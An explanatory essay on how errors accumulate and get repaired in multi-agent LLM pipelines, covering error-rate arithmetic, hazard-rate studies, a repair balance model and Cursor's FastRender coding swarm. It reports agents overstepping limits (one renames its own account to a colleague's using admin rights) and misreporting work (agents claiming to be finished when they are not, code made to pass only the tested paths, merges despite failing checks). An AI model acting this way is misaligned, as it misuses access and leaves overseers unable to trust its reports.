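# Error tolerance in multi-agent pipelines: when a low, steady error rate is acceptable

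## Steps, errors and how they add up

In a multi-agent pipeline, some AI agents take the output of others as their input. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and its own task. It reads its instructions, takes a step such as searching the web or editing a file, looks at the result, and takes the next step, until it stops. Ordinary software called a harness starts the agents, gives them their tools and passes messages between them.

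Suppose a company wants a weekly report on the price of copper. A researcher agent collects figures from the web, an analyst agent computes the trends, a writer agent drafts the text, and a reviewer agent checks the draft against the sources and sends it back if something is wrong. A handoff is any point where one agent's output becomes another's input. The reviewer is a gate, a check that work must pass before it goes further. Coordination is the set of rules and roles that determine which agent does what, who sees whose work and who repairs what. Published systems look much like this. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs of several in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, including runs of Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and use a terminal.

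### Error rate, open errors and failure

All of these agents make mistakes, which can be measured in three ways. The per-step error rate is the probability that one step by one agent produces a wrong result, such as a price that the researcher copies incorrectly. The number of open errors is the number of mistakes that remain unrepaired at a given moment. The failure rate of the final product is the share of finished reports that contain a flaw that matters to the reader.

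A task can fail completely even when the per-step error rate is low. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. Perhaps two of its 98 actions were wrong in themselves, a per-step error rate of about 2%. But neither error was corrected, and the agent reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The task failed completely. Those 81 turns are secondary errors, meaning mistakes caused by an earlier mistake. Whether to count them is a matter of convention, so a per-step error rate means little unless we know whether it includes them.

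Long-lived open errors seem to be typical of runs that fail. In 88 failed question-answering runs, Wang and colleagues found that the original fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and that the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was another 67% of the run. (A language model did the annotation, without a check of agreement among human readers. The sample also contains only failures, so it gives no idea how often agents repair their errors in runs that succeed.)

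Some builders of multi-agent pipelines deliberately accept a low error rate. If agents repair errors as fast as they make them, the number of unrepaired errors stays constant, and the pipeline is in a steady state. This approach works only if the failure rate of the final product stays acceptable while the per-step error rate remains above zero. The simplest model of a pipeline suggests that this is hard to achieve.

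### The chain formula

Call the per-step error rate e. One step comes out right with probability 1 − e. If the second step's chances do not depend on how the first one went, both come out right with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and each further step multiplies the result by 1 − e again. So:

P(no error in n steps) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 1%, a run of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of containing no error, and a run of 500 steps has less than a 1% chance. Dividing the same steps among several agents doesn't change these probabilities. If the four agents in the copper example take 25 steps each, each has about a 78% chance of finishing without an error, and the chance that all four do is again about 37%.

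| Per-step error rate | Clean run of 100 steps | Clean run of 500 steps | Length at which a clean run becomes less likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 6,932 steps |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write it as ln(s) / ln(1 − e), the number of steps at which the chance of a run without errors drops to s. They conclude that once e is small, cutting it by a factor of ten makes the achievable run about ten times longer, so an improvement that looks trivial on a test of single steps can matter a great deal over a long task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use the same arithmetic to show that at a 1% error rate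 per step, one should expect failure after about 100 steps. That is the mean position of the first error, and the median is 69. Their own system completed more than a million steps by voting at each one.

The 37% figure is low partly because it counts only runs with no errors at all. At a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the expected number of errors is one, and under the same assumptions about 92% of runs contain two or fewer. That second figure is more relevant when the product can survive a couple of mistakes or a reviewer can find them.

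The formula rests on four assumptions:

- Every step is necessary. In practice the researcher may copy a figure wrongly that the writer never uses.
- Errors are independent of one another.
- The rate e is the same at step 400 as at step 4.
- Nobody repairs anything.

Each method for tolerating errors targets one of these assumptions. Repair removes the last one. Redundancy removes the first, because when a step is attempted several times, no single attempt has to be right. Gates and votes also lower the rate of errors that reach the next agent.

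The formula assumes that errors are independent. When errors cluster in the same runs, a given average error rate leaves more clean runs than the formula predicts. In an extreme case, if one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the other 99 are perfect, the average per-step error rate is 1%, but 99% of runs are clean at any length. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states more generally that multiplying the steps' average success rates understates reliability when errors are positively correlated in this way. It reports little evidence on the size of the effect, with a small positive correlation in one of four conditions (reasoning chains that share a context) and few direct measurements in deployed agents.

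### Whether the rate is constant

The third assumption has had the most attention, largely because of one dataset. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave agents 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and recorded how long each task takes a skilled human. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) summarises each model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time.

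Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that success rates fell with task length in a pattern roughly like radioactive decay. His model is the chain formula with minutes of human working time in place of steps. In this model, the agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not failed yet, its chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work is always the same. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

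The constant-hazard model predicts that the horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data at the time, the measured horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered the difference between a quarter and a third to be within the noise. However, the METR study found that the 80% horizons of AI models in general were a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons, which is also shorter than predicted. Human results differed from the predictions more clearly. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies 6% success at twelve hours, but their measured success rate at that length was still above 20%.

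In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents probably do not have a constant hazard after all, and that their hazard falls the further they get into a task. A reanalysis had fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, a standard generalisation of exponential decay whose extra parameter, k, lets the hazard fall over time (k below 1) or rise (k above 1). The value of k was below 1 for all the models, clustering around 0.6, and was 0.37 for humans.

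That conclusion has a flaw, which Ord's first paper had already noted in a footnote. If half the tasks have a constant 1% error rate per step and the other half a constant 10%, the average rate at the first step is 5.5%. By the twenty-first step, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the remaining runs are mostly on easy tasks and their average rate is about 2%. The hazard appears to fall, though it has not fallen on any single task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if a horizon curve has the shape METR fits and is not too steep, hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task can all produce it exactly, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

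Zhao tests whether the hazard is constant or falling by using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task should be as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard falls as the work goes on, the one long task should be easier to survive than the two short ones. In METR's public data, none of the 95% intervals that Zhao treats as formal evidence pointed clearly to a falling hazard. When Zhao compared runs from separate batches in the older of two data releases, the intervals for all five frontier models pointed the other way. The newer release is much less clear, with the same result for three of five models in that comparison and for none of ten when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times came from timed attempts.

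Even the stronger result depends on the assumption that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that carries on, and METR's data don't include the same task at two lengths. Longer tasks may be harder for agents than the time they take humans suggests. A constant error rate therefore remains the default, mainly because nobody has established whether the real rate rises or falls during a task. This is a problem for anyone who needs high reliability, because by Ord's account two curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty in the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time.

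Studies that vary the length of the work directly also disagree. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on short, medium, long and very long tasks and describes the decay as worse than the chain formula predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on tasks four times as long, but it managed only 22.2%. However, the average over all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the formula gives about 34%. (Applying the formula to the average is not quite the same as averaging the ten predictions, but the gap is wide.) The explanation offered for the faster decay, positive correlation between errors, is also not enough by itself, because correlation at a fixed error rate makes error-free runs more common, so the error rate itself has to rise.

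Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine mostly older models on synthetic tasks with exact answers, for 10,664 runs in all. The chain formula's shape fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The exceptions can be dramatic. On a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at 8 steps, which predicts 76% at 16 steps. It got 13%. Within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. This is suggestive, but agents in the study rarely recovered from a wrong turn, so some of the later "errors" may be correct work on a wrong starting value. (The paper's projections to real benchmarks are best ignored: they do not follow from the per-step reliability it states.)

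### Errors that raise the error rate

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate new errors from inherited ones. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. They scored a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong.

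All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the group, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to drop that far. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the run went on.

Accuracy might have fallen because models often do worse with longer inputs, whatever the inputs contain, or because the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to include wrong answers at a chosen rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length does matter, but the largest models (over 200 billion parameters) remained nearly perfect. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell, even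 in larger models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They guess, plausibly, that it happens because a language model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

This makes the chain formula less useful for planning, since e then depends on how many errors have already happened. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where they write out their reasoning before they answer, are a large exception. Their accuracy held steady at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The task is artificial, and the authors caution that doing well on it doesn't guarantee doing well on real work, though they report that earlier errors had the same effect on non-thinking agents in three more realistic benchmarks.

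Later work suggests that the problem has not gone away, but does not settle how much of it remains in newer models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave models the same problems with and without wrong answers earlier in the conversation, and tested whether a model's accuracy on a problem without them predicted its accuracy with them. For GPT-4.1, after two of its own wrong answers, the rank correlation was only 0.13. It was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that these models are partly protected on problems they find easy. However, a rank correlation does not measure how far accuracy dropped.

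One remedy is to remove the errors from the context. When Sinha and colleagues removed earlier turns, self-conditioning eased, while asking models to check their own answers did not fully fix it. A handoff can have the same effect without an extra step, because the analyst in the copper example starts without the researcher's transcript of failed searches. But the analyst still inherits the researcher's figures, right or wrong. Removing context can also do harm. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, cites earlier work in which retries went wrong more often when the failed attempt stayed in the context. But it argues that clearing the context removes the diagnosis along with the failed attempt. In Mittal's experiments, a shortened history made success fall faster with length, possibly because the agents lost intermediate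 results they needed.

The error rate also depends on the kind of step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Thomas Serval tracked three parts of one long task separately. Errors in recognising duplicate records rose as the run went on, errors in processing the current record stayed about level, and the model made no errors in keeping a counter. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each step, the counter failed in every run, but processing of the current record was affected far less. A single e for a whole agent averages over these differences, and a short test with a clean context may miss the component that fails first.

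## When errors are repaired as fast as they are made

The chain formula assumes that agents never repair errors. When they do, the number of unrepaired errors at a given moment matters more than the chance of an error-free run. A simple model shows when that number stays level and when it grows.

### The balance model

Imagine a group of coding agents that edit one shared program around the clock. Three quantities determine how many errors are open:

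- a is the number of fresh errors that the agents make per hour.
- m is the repair rate, the share of open errors that the agents repair per hour.
- r is the number of secondary errors that each open error causes per hour, for instance because another agent builds on the faulty code.

If E errors are open, their number changes at this rate per hour:

change in E = a + rE − mE

The number stops changing when a = (m − r)E, so the steady state is:

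E = a / (m − r)

This only works if r is below m. In that case the count also returns to the steady state after a disturbance, because the agents repair more errors than appear when the count is high, and fewer when it is low. If r equals m, the secondary errors cancel out all the repair work and the count rises by a every hour. If r is greater than m, the count grows exponentially, and it would do so even if the agents stopped making fresh errors. (In reality the growth ends when every new piece of work is faulty, but by then the project has failed.)

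In an invented example, the agents make 1,000 changes an hour and 2% of them are faulty, so a = 20. They repair half of the open errors each hour, so m = 0.5. Each open error causes a secondary error every ten hours on average, so r = 0.1. The steady state is 20 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 50 open errors. At that level, the agents add 20 fresh errors and 5 secondary ones an hour, and they repair 25.

By Little's law, a general result about queues, the average number of items in a stable system equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time they stay. Here 50 errors are open and 25 arrive per hour, so each stays open for two hours on average. The law holds for any order of repairs and any variation in repair times, so an operator can estimate the average lifetime of an error from two counts, without tracking individual errors. The arrival rate has to include secondary errors. Dividing 50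 by only the 20 fresh errors per hour would overestimate the average lifetime at two and a half hours.

The threshold is easier to grasp in terms of this lifetime. An error that stays open for two hours and causes 0.1 secondary errors an hour causes 0.2 of them before an agent repairs it. A steady state exists as long as each error causes fewer than one other error in its lifetime, which is also the condition for an epidemic to die out. With r = 0.1, the agents must therefore repair errors within ten hours on average, but the number of open errors becomes unmanageable well before that:

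| Average time an error stays open | Secondary errors per error | Open errors in the steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1 | 22 |
| 2 hours | 0.2 | 50 |
| 5 hours | 0.5 | 200 |
| 8 hours | 0.8 | 800 |
| 9 hours | 0.9 | 1,800 |
| 10 hours | 1.0 | none |

The rate of fresh errors, a, does not appear in this condition, so it does not affect whether a steady state exists, only how many errors are open in it. A pipeline that gets 2% of its changes wrong can be stable, while one that gets 0.1% wrong can slowly accumulate open errors without limit.

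### Limited repair capacity

So far, we have assumed that the agents repair half of the open errors each hour, however many there are. Real repairs take computing time and occupy a limited number of agents. Suppose the agents can repair at most 30 errors an hour. Up to 60 open errors, the limit makes no difference. Above 60, the agents repair 30 an hour while new errors arrive at 20 + 0.1E an hour, and the two rates are equal at 100 open errors.

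That is a tipping point. If a bad change to a widely used component raises the count to 90, then 29 errors arrive in the next hour and the agents repair 30, so the count falls, although it takes about 14 hours to get back to 60. If the change instead raises the count to 110, then 31 errors arrive and the agents still repair 30. The count passes 200 after about 23 hours and keeps rising faster.

Doubling the number of agents that write code without adding repair capacity removes the steady state, because 40 new errors an hour exceed 30 repairs. A much smaller expansion is enough to do this. At 1,100 changes an hour, the steady state rises only from 50 open errors to 55, but the tipping point falls from 100 to 80. At 1,200 changes, both are 60, and beyond that the agents can't keep up at any number of open errors. Someone watching only the number of open errors would get very little warning.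 If repair capacity doubles along with output, the steady state and the tipping point also double, to 100 and 200.

*Effect of Manpower Deployment and Bug Generation on Software Error Models* (Shooman and Natarajan, 1977) describes this kind of threshold for debugging a program in which the remaining errors generate new ones, while the available staff can correct only a fixed number per month. If the program starts with more errors than the fixed correction rate divided by the rate at which each error generates others, the errors grow exponentially and debugging is out of control. Software managers told Shooman and Natarajan that this happened on rare occasions, and that the company then either scrapped and rewrote the program or brought in a more experienced team. The assumption that errors multiply in proportion to their number came from reasoning and these conversations, so the general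 pattern carries over but the particular figures do not.

Shooman and Natarajan's model includes no new work, which suggests a way to stop runaway error growth. If the agents in the illustration stop all new work and only repair, the tipping point moves from 100 open errors to at least 300, so a pipeline whose errors are growing out of control at 150 can still recover. Stopping the repairs too early is a risk, however. Shooman and Natarajan describe a cycle in which managers take debuggers off a project as errors decline, errors grow again, and the debuggers have to come back.

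### Why a snapshot is rarely clean

In a steady state, the number of open errors fluctuates around its average but is rarely zero, even in a small pipeline. With 100 changes an hour and the same rates as before, an average of 5 errors are open. If errors arise and disappear independently of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, and the chance of finding none at a given moment is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. Secondary errors make the count a little more uneven, which raises the chance to about 1.2% at the same average. With an average of 50 open errors, there is practically never a moment with none. For an even chance of finding none, the average would have to be about 0.7.

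It makes more sense to freeze a copy and clean that. The copy gets no new errors, so even if r stays at 0.1, the expected number of open errors falls from 50 to below one in ten hours, while other agents keep working on the live version. Lin suggests this arrangement in *Towards self-driving codebases* for the swarms of coding agents at the software company Cursor. Someone also has to copy the repairs back to the live version, or the next copy will contain many of the same errors.

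### Repairs that cause new errors

Repairs can introduce new errors. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, put the chance that fixing a defect introduces another at 20–50%. He gave two reasons: a defect that looks local often has effects elsewhere in the system, which a quick repair overlooks, and the person who makes the repair is usually not the person who wrote the code.

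In the balance model, let f be the number of new errors per successful repair, and b the number of secondary errors per hour that come from work built on an open error. Then r = b + fm. With m = 0.5 and b = 0, Brooks's lower figure of 20% gives the r of 0.1 used in the illustration. At 50%, the steady state rises from 50 open errors to 80.

When repair capacity is limited, secondary errors from faulty repairs behave differently from those caused by building on faulty work. If one repair in five is faulty, 30 repairs an hour create 6 new errors, however many errors are open. With 20 fresh errors, that makes 26 an hour against 30 repairs, so the agents can eventually clear any burst. If half of the repairs are faulty, however, 35 errors arrive per hour at full capacity and there is no steady state. The tipping point at 100 exists only if the secondary errors come from building on faulty work.

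Reliability engineers call this imperfect debugging. The earliest models of software reliability assumed that every repair succeeds. According to *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019), Goel and Okumoto were the first to allow for repairs that fail to remove a fault, and Mahapatra and Roy later included a probability that the repair introduces a new one. A model by Yamada, which *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) lists among others, starts with N faults, of which testers find and remove a share c per unit of time while new faults enter at a constant rate αN. The expected number found by time t is:

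N(1 − e^(−ct))(1 − α/c) + αNt

Only the first term levels off, so the testers never stop finding faults. The number of faults still in the program settles at αN/c, the arrival rate divided by the repair rate. This is the balance model's steady state when r is zero.

A program can be getting worse even when its error count is steady. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, analysed 21 releases of OS/360 and proposed as a law that a system becomes less structured over time unless somebody works specifically to prevent it. On their fitted curve, the share of modules that a release had to change rose from 14% to about two thirds. The data scatter widely, and Belady and Lehman called this share an inadequate measure of complexity. They also built a model in which each round of changes removes some faults and creates others. In that model, even when the two numbers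 are equal, the variety of faults doubles every round, because there are faults in repairs, faults in repairs of repairs, and so on.

That doubling comes from their model, not a measurement, but it points to a weakness in the balance model, which treats m as fixed. If growing disorder slows repairs so that m drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the number of open errors doubles from 50 to 100, even though the agents make errors no more often than before.

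### How often agents' repairs break something

The most direct measurements come from Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 programming requests each. An agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on whatever code the previous request had left behind. Hidden tests checked the result, but the agent never learned the outcome. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

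Models made new errors at a fairly steady rate. In chains with no failures so far, 3–6% of requests produced the first one, and assuming a constant rate for each model predicts the share of chains with no failures to within three percentage points. However, only 14–33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, and those repairs came within one or two requests.

Cuadron and Gupta then gave the agents one round of repair after a failure. Some agents heard only that verification had failed, and others also heard which tests had failed. For two models they report both how many rounds fixed the problem and how many broke a test that had passed before:

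| Model and message | Rounds that fixed the problem | Rounds that broke a passing test | Ratio of broken to fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, bare message | 16.8% | 7.2% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, tests named | 44.5% | 12.0% | 0.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, bare message | 12.6% | 4.9% | 0.39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, tests named | 37.1% | 12.6% | 0.34 |

The last column, a simple division, is a rough estimate of f. All four values lie within Brooks's range, but this doesn't mean much, since one round can break several things and hidden tests miss some of the damage. Still, the share of faulty rounds (5–13%) makes agents' repairs look safer than they are, because most rounds don't repair anything. Across all ten models, sending the bare message after failed requests raised the share of chains that ended correctly by 1 to 22 points, and the share in which a passing test broke at some point by 3 to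 9 points.

Other studies give figures of a similar size. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) had four agents fix bugs that require edits in several places. One of them, Qwen Code, made improvements in 125 of 396 attempts and broke something that had worked in 41, or about one regression for every three improvements. *TensorBench* (2026), which covers patches in general and not just repairs, found that the share breaking at least one existing test ranged from 16.1% for Claude 4.7 to 36.7% for Codex 5.4. Codex 5.4 solved more tasks than Codex 5.3, but a larger share of its patches broke existing tests, so a better model is not necessarily safer at making repairs.

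*TDAD* (2026) found that no patch both solved its issue and caused a regression, so a pipeline could reject every patch that breaks a test and lose hardly any good ones. When agents checked the tests that their change might affect, the share of issues they solved fell only from 31% to 29%. The result concerns a single model, and I would not assume it holds for the long chains of Cuadron and Gupta, where agents mostly broke behaviour they had added a few requests earlier.

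Evidence for the other kind of secondary error, b, is also fairly good. GPT-6 Astra failed 28.5% of the requests that came right after an error nobody had pointed out, and 13.5% of the same requests when it worked from the human developers' correct code. The figures were 25.0% and 5.6% for Kimi K3, and 21.8% and 13.1% for Claude Fable 5, though the difference for Claude Fable 5 could be chance. The comparison with the developers' code is needed because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder anyway.

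*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to make CronTab, a scheduling library, work under Python 3. Its change passed the tests but fixed only the code they exercised. In a later task, 8 of 10 tests failed because of undefined names in code unrelated to that task. Belady and Lehman suspected that the human maintainers of OS/360 also removed the symptoms of faults and left the causes.

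Errors may multiply faster than in the balance model. In continuations of chains that already contained an error, Claude Fable 5 failed 8% of requests with no open defect beneath them, 13% with one, 36% with two and over 90% with five or more. Chains with many open defects were probably already difficult, so the defects probably did not cause the whole rise. If they caused much of it, a tipping point can exist even with unlimited repair capacity, because secondary errors grow faster than repairs.

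### Conditions for a steady state

Agents have to detect errors, and quickly. The balance model gives every open error some chance of repair, but an error that nobody detects has none. If 10% of the fresh errors in the illustration escape for good, at least 2 more pile up every hour, or 336 in a week, while the number of known errors looks perfectly level. Flexcompute, an engineering software company, makes a similar argument about delay on its blog, that errors accumulate when checks come hours or days after the work, though it supports this only with two contrasting anecdotes. Cuadron and Gupta's results are stronger evidence. When Claude Fable 5 repaired an error straight away, it failed the next request 5.7% of the time, compared with 22.7% when the repair did not succeed. (The errors it managed to repair may have been the easier ones.)

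Repeated attempts don't make up for a poor diagnosis. After the bare message, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its errors in the first round, but only 12% of the remaining errors in the second round and 2% in the eighth, and 46% were still open at the end. A pipeline can therefore repair new errors at a high rate and still accumulate old ones. Naming the failing tests raises the number of successful repairs and, in the figures above, lowers the number of breakages per repair.

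An agent also has to own each repair. An error that falls outside every agent's task has an m of zero, and if five agents attempt the same repair, they use up the capacity of all five and may undo one another's work. Belady and Lehman asked for well-defined responsibilities and accurate documentation for this reason. It probably helps if the owner knows the code. Cuadron and Gupta sometimes told agents that correct work was wrong. Agents that continued in their original conversation broke the work in 1.4–1.7% of these rounds, compared with 3.5–11.4% for agents that started afresh. The two tests did not use all the same models, so the comparison is only suggestive. The result conflicts with the advice to clear an agent's context so that its past errors do not lead to more. A fresh agent with a precise account of the failure and of the earlier decisions may be a workable compromise.

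Repair capacity has to grow with output, with some to spare. In the illustration, the agents normally make 25 of a possible 30 repairs an hour, which leaves only 5 an hour to absorb a burst of errors. Moving agents from new work to repairs is especially effective when the count starts to climb, because it both lowers a and raises the limit on repairs. But the move has to happen before the count reaches the tipping point, which depends on b, and few operators measure b. They could estimate it as Cuadron and Gupta did, by giving agents the same task on faulty and on corrected code and comparing the failure rates.

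## Coding swarms that tolerate broken commits

The main public claim that a swarm of agents kept its errors at a steady level comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In January 2026, it published FastRender, an experimental web browser that hundreds of agents wrote in about a week. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind it, let the agents commit broken code and reported that other agents repaired it quickly enough to keep the number of errors low. Other programmers then found that the published code did not compile. In July, Cursor compared the old swarm with a redesigned one on a different task, and in one of the runs the old swarm went out of control within two hours.

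### From a shared file to planners and workers

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes starting with a single agent, which lost track of its plan and kept declaring success. He then put many agents to work on the same code. At first, they all had the same role and coordinated through a shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To keep two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before claiming one, and the others couldn't use the file until that agent released the lock.

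Agents held locks too long, did not release them, failed while holding them, or edited the file without them. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This method was more robust, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, since none was responsible for the project as a whole.

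Dividing the agents into roles worked better, though it took Lin several attempts. In one version, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance and an executor assigned it to workers, so the slowest worker held up everyone. In the next, Lin had the executor do the planning too and removed the judge, a separate agent that checked whether the work was finished. The executor then had too many jobs. It paused at random, did work it should have assigned, and claimed to be finished when it wasn't.

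In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code without contacting other workers, and sends a single report to the planner that requested the task. The report covers the finished work, departures from the plan, and the worker's concerns, so the planner responsible for that part of the code learns of problems the worker noticed and can assign the repair.

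### Why Cursor stopped requiring correct commits

A commit is a set of changes that a programmer or agent saves to the shared code. Before the code can run, a compiler has to translate it into a program, which fails if the compiler finds a mistake such as a call to a function that no longer exists. FastRender is written in Rust, a language with an especially strict compiler.

At first, Lin required every commit to be completely correct, so a single typo or changed interface could stop the whole system. Workers abandoned their own tasks to fix unrelated problems, and many got in each other's way trying to fix the same one.

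A strict rule causes long delays at this speed. Suppose the swarm makes 1,000 commits an hour and a worker needs five minutes to compile and test its change. About 83 other commits arrive in that time, so the worker has tested its change against an outdated version. If it tests again, the same thing will happen unless the other workers wait.

The integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all work and merged it into the shared code, had a similar problem. Every change from hundreds of workers had to go through it, and at 1,000 commits an hour, a single agent has 3.6 seconds for each. Lin removed it and wrote in January that workers could already handle conflicts between their changes themselves.

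After that, workers could commit code with errors in it and rely on other agents to repair them. Lin describes the resulting error rate as "small and constant" and says the code is rarely completely clean but does not deteriorate. In an interview with the blogger Simon Willison, he added that the errors are small, such as a syntax error, and that agents fix them within a few commits (extracts in Willison, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026). This approach requires cleaning up a frozen copy of the code before release.

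Lin's best evidence for stability comes from a later run, in which the agents split the browser into many self-contained packages. The code became badly broken, but the agents brought it back towards a working state within a few days, which a swarm past its tipping point could not have done. However, Lin gives no count of open errors for either run, so others cannot check his impression that errors stayed "small and constant".

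His two accounts also differ on the size of the experiment:

| | Lin's February post | Lin's January interview |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | several hundred at the peak of most runs | about 2,000 |
| Commits per hour | about 1,000 at the peak | "thousands" |

The rates may differ partly because the figures in the post describe only one machine. In the interview, he said he had divided the project among several machines, each running about 300 agents. But the whole project had nearly 30,000 commits by then, which is fewer than 180 an hour even if the agents made all of them in the week-long run. Unless the public history leaves out many commits, either rate can only have been a short peak. The uncertainty matters because "a few commits" could mean a few seconds or more than a minute.

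### The published code did not compile

Two days after Cursor's announcement, a programmer tried to build the browser, and the compiler stopped with 34 errors and 94 warnings. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly either, and that agents had merged recent changes while automatic checks were failing.

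Lin replied on Hacker News, as wilsonzlin, that some build errors had since been fixed and that the failing check was not a standard one. Willison followed the new build instructions on 19 January and got a working browser window (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note on Cursor's post of the same name).

A swarm can have a steady error rate and still never produce a build that compiles. One error anywhere in a package is enough to stop it from compiling, so a build is clean only when there are no such errors. As the balance model showed, that is already rare with an average of five open errors, and with 34 it practically never happens. Lin's claim would therefore lead us to expect one hundred failures in a row, provided that the swarm's steady state contains more than a handful of errors.

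The check also covers very little time. 100 commits take six minutes at 1,000 commits an hour, and a little over half an hour at the average of 180. One error that went unfixed for that long would have broken all of them, so the result doesn't support the further suggestion by embedding-shapes that the code had never compiled. They also guessed that the agents never ran the compiler, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's description of hundreds of agents compiling at once until the disk could not keep up.

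The 34 errors cast some doubt on the claim that agents fix errors within a few commits. By Little's law, if 34 errors are open and each stays open for five commits, the agents must introduce about seven new errors with every commit, which is implausibly many if each error is a separate mistake. But renaming one function can produce an error message at every place that calls it, so 34 messages may come from only two or three mistakes. The count of 34 may also be too low, since a compiler can stop before it has checked everything, and embedding-shapes expected more errors to appear once the first ones were fixed.

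Compiling the code at regular intervals across the week would show whether the number of errors was steady or rising. The project's history is public, so anyone with enough computing time could do this. Neither Lin nor embedding-shapes reports such results, and the dispute over the browser remains open until someone does.

Cursor's clearer mistake was to publish the live version without the clean-up that Lin considers necessary. The browser went from not compiling to compiling in a few days, but we don't know how much of that work agents did, so the episode is little evidence of how well they can do the clean-up. On Hacker News, one commenter found a commit in which Cursor's agent was at least involved. The critic, who posts there as embedding-shape, noticed that the names attached to the commits kept changing and concluded that Cursor had patched the code by hand. Another commenter pointed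 out that some of those names are defaults a machine uses when nobody has set one.

### Errors that no compiler reports

The errors Lin tolerated are unusually easy to repair. A compiler finds them within minutes, gives the file and line, and reports them to every agent that tries to build the code. Many other errors produce no message. The browser's code compiled, but when Willison ran it, the name on its tab was garbled, Google's buttons had the wrong style with a huge plus sign floating near one of them, and a closing quotation mark on his own site appeared several times.

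Cursor's agents had a way to notice such faults. Lin told Willison that the harness fed screenshots of rendered pages back to the model and had earlier compared them with a correct image. But this only covers faults that are visible on the compared pages. Lin also mentions memory leaks and deadlocks (where parts of a program wait for each other forever), which humans would have noticed but agents often did not. He had to add tools to manage the program's use of resources so that the swarm could recover.

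A build that is usually broken makes this worse. Nobody can test how a program behaves until it compiles, so compiler errors hide errors in behaviour. Dividing the code into separate packages, as Lin did later, helps because agents can compile and test one package while another is broken.

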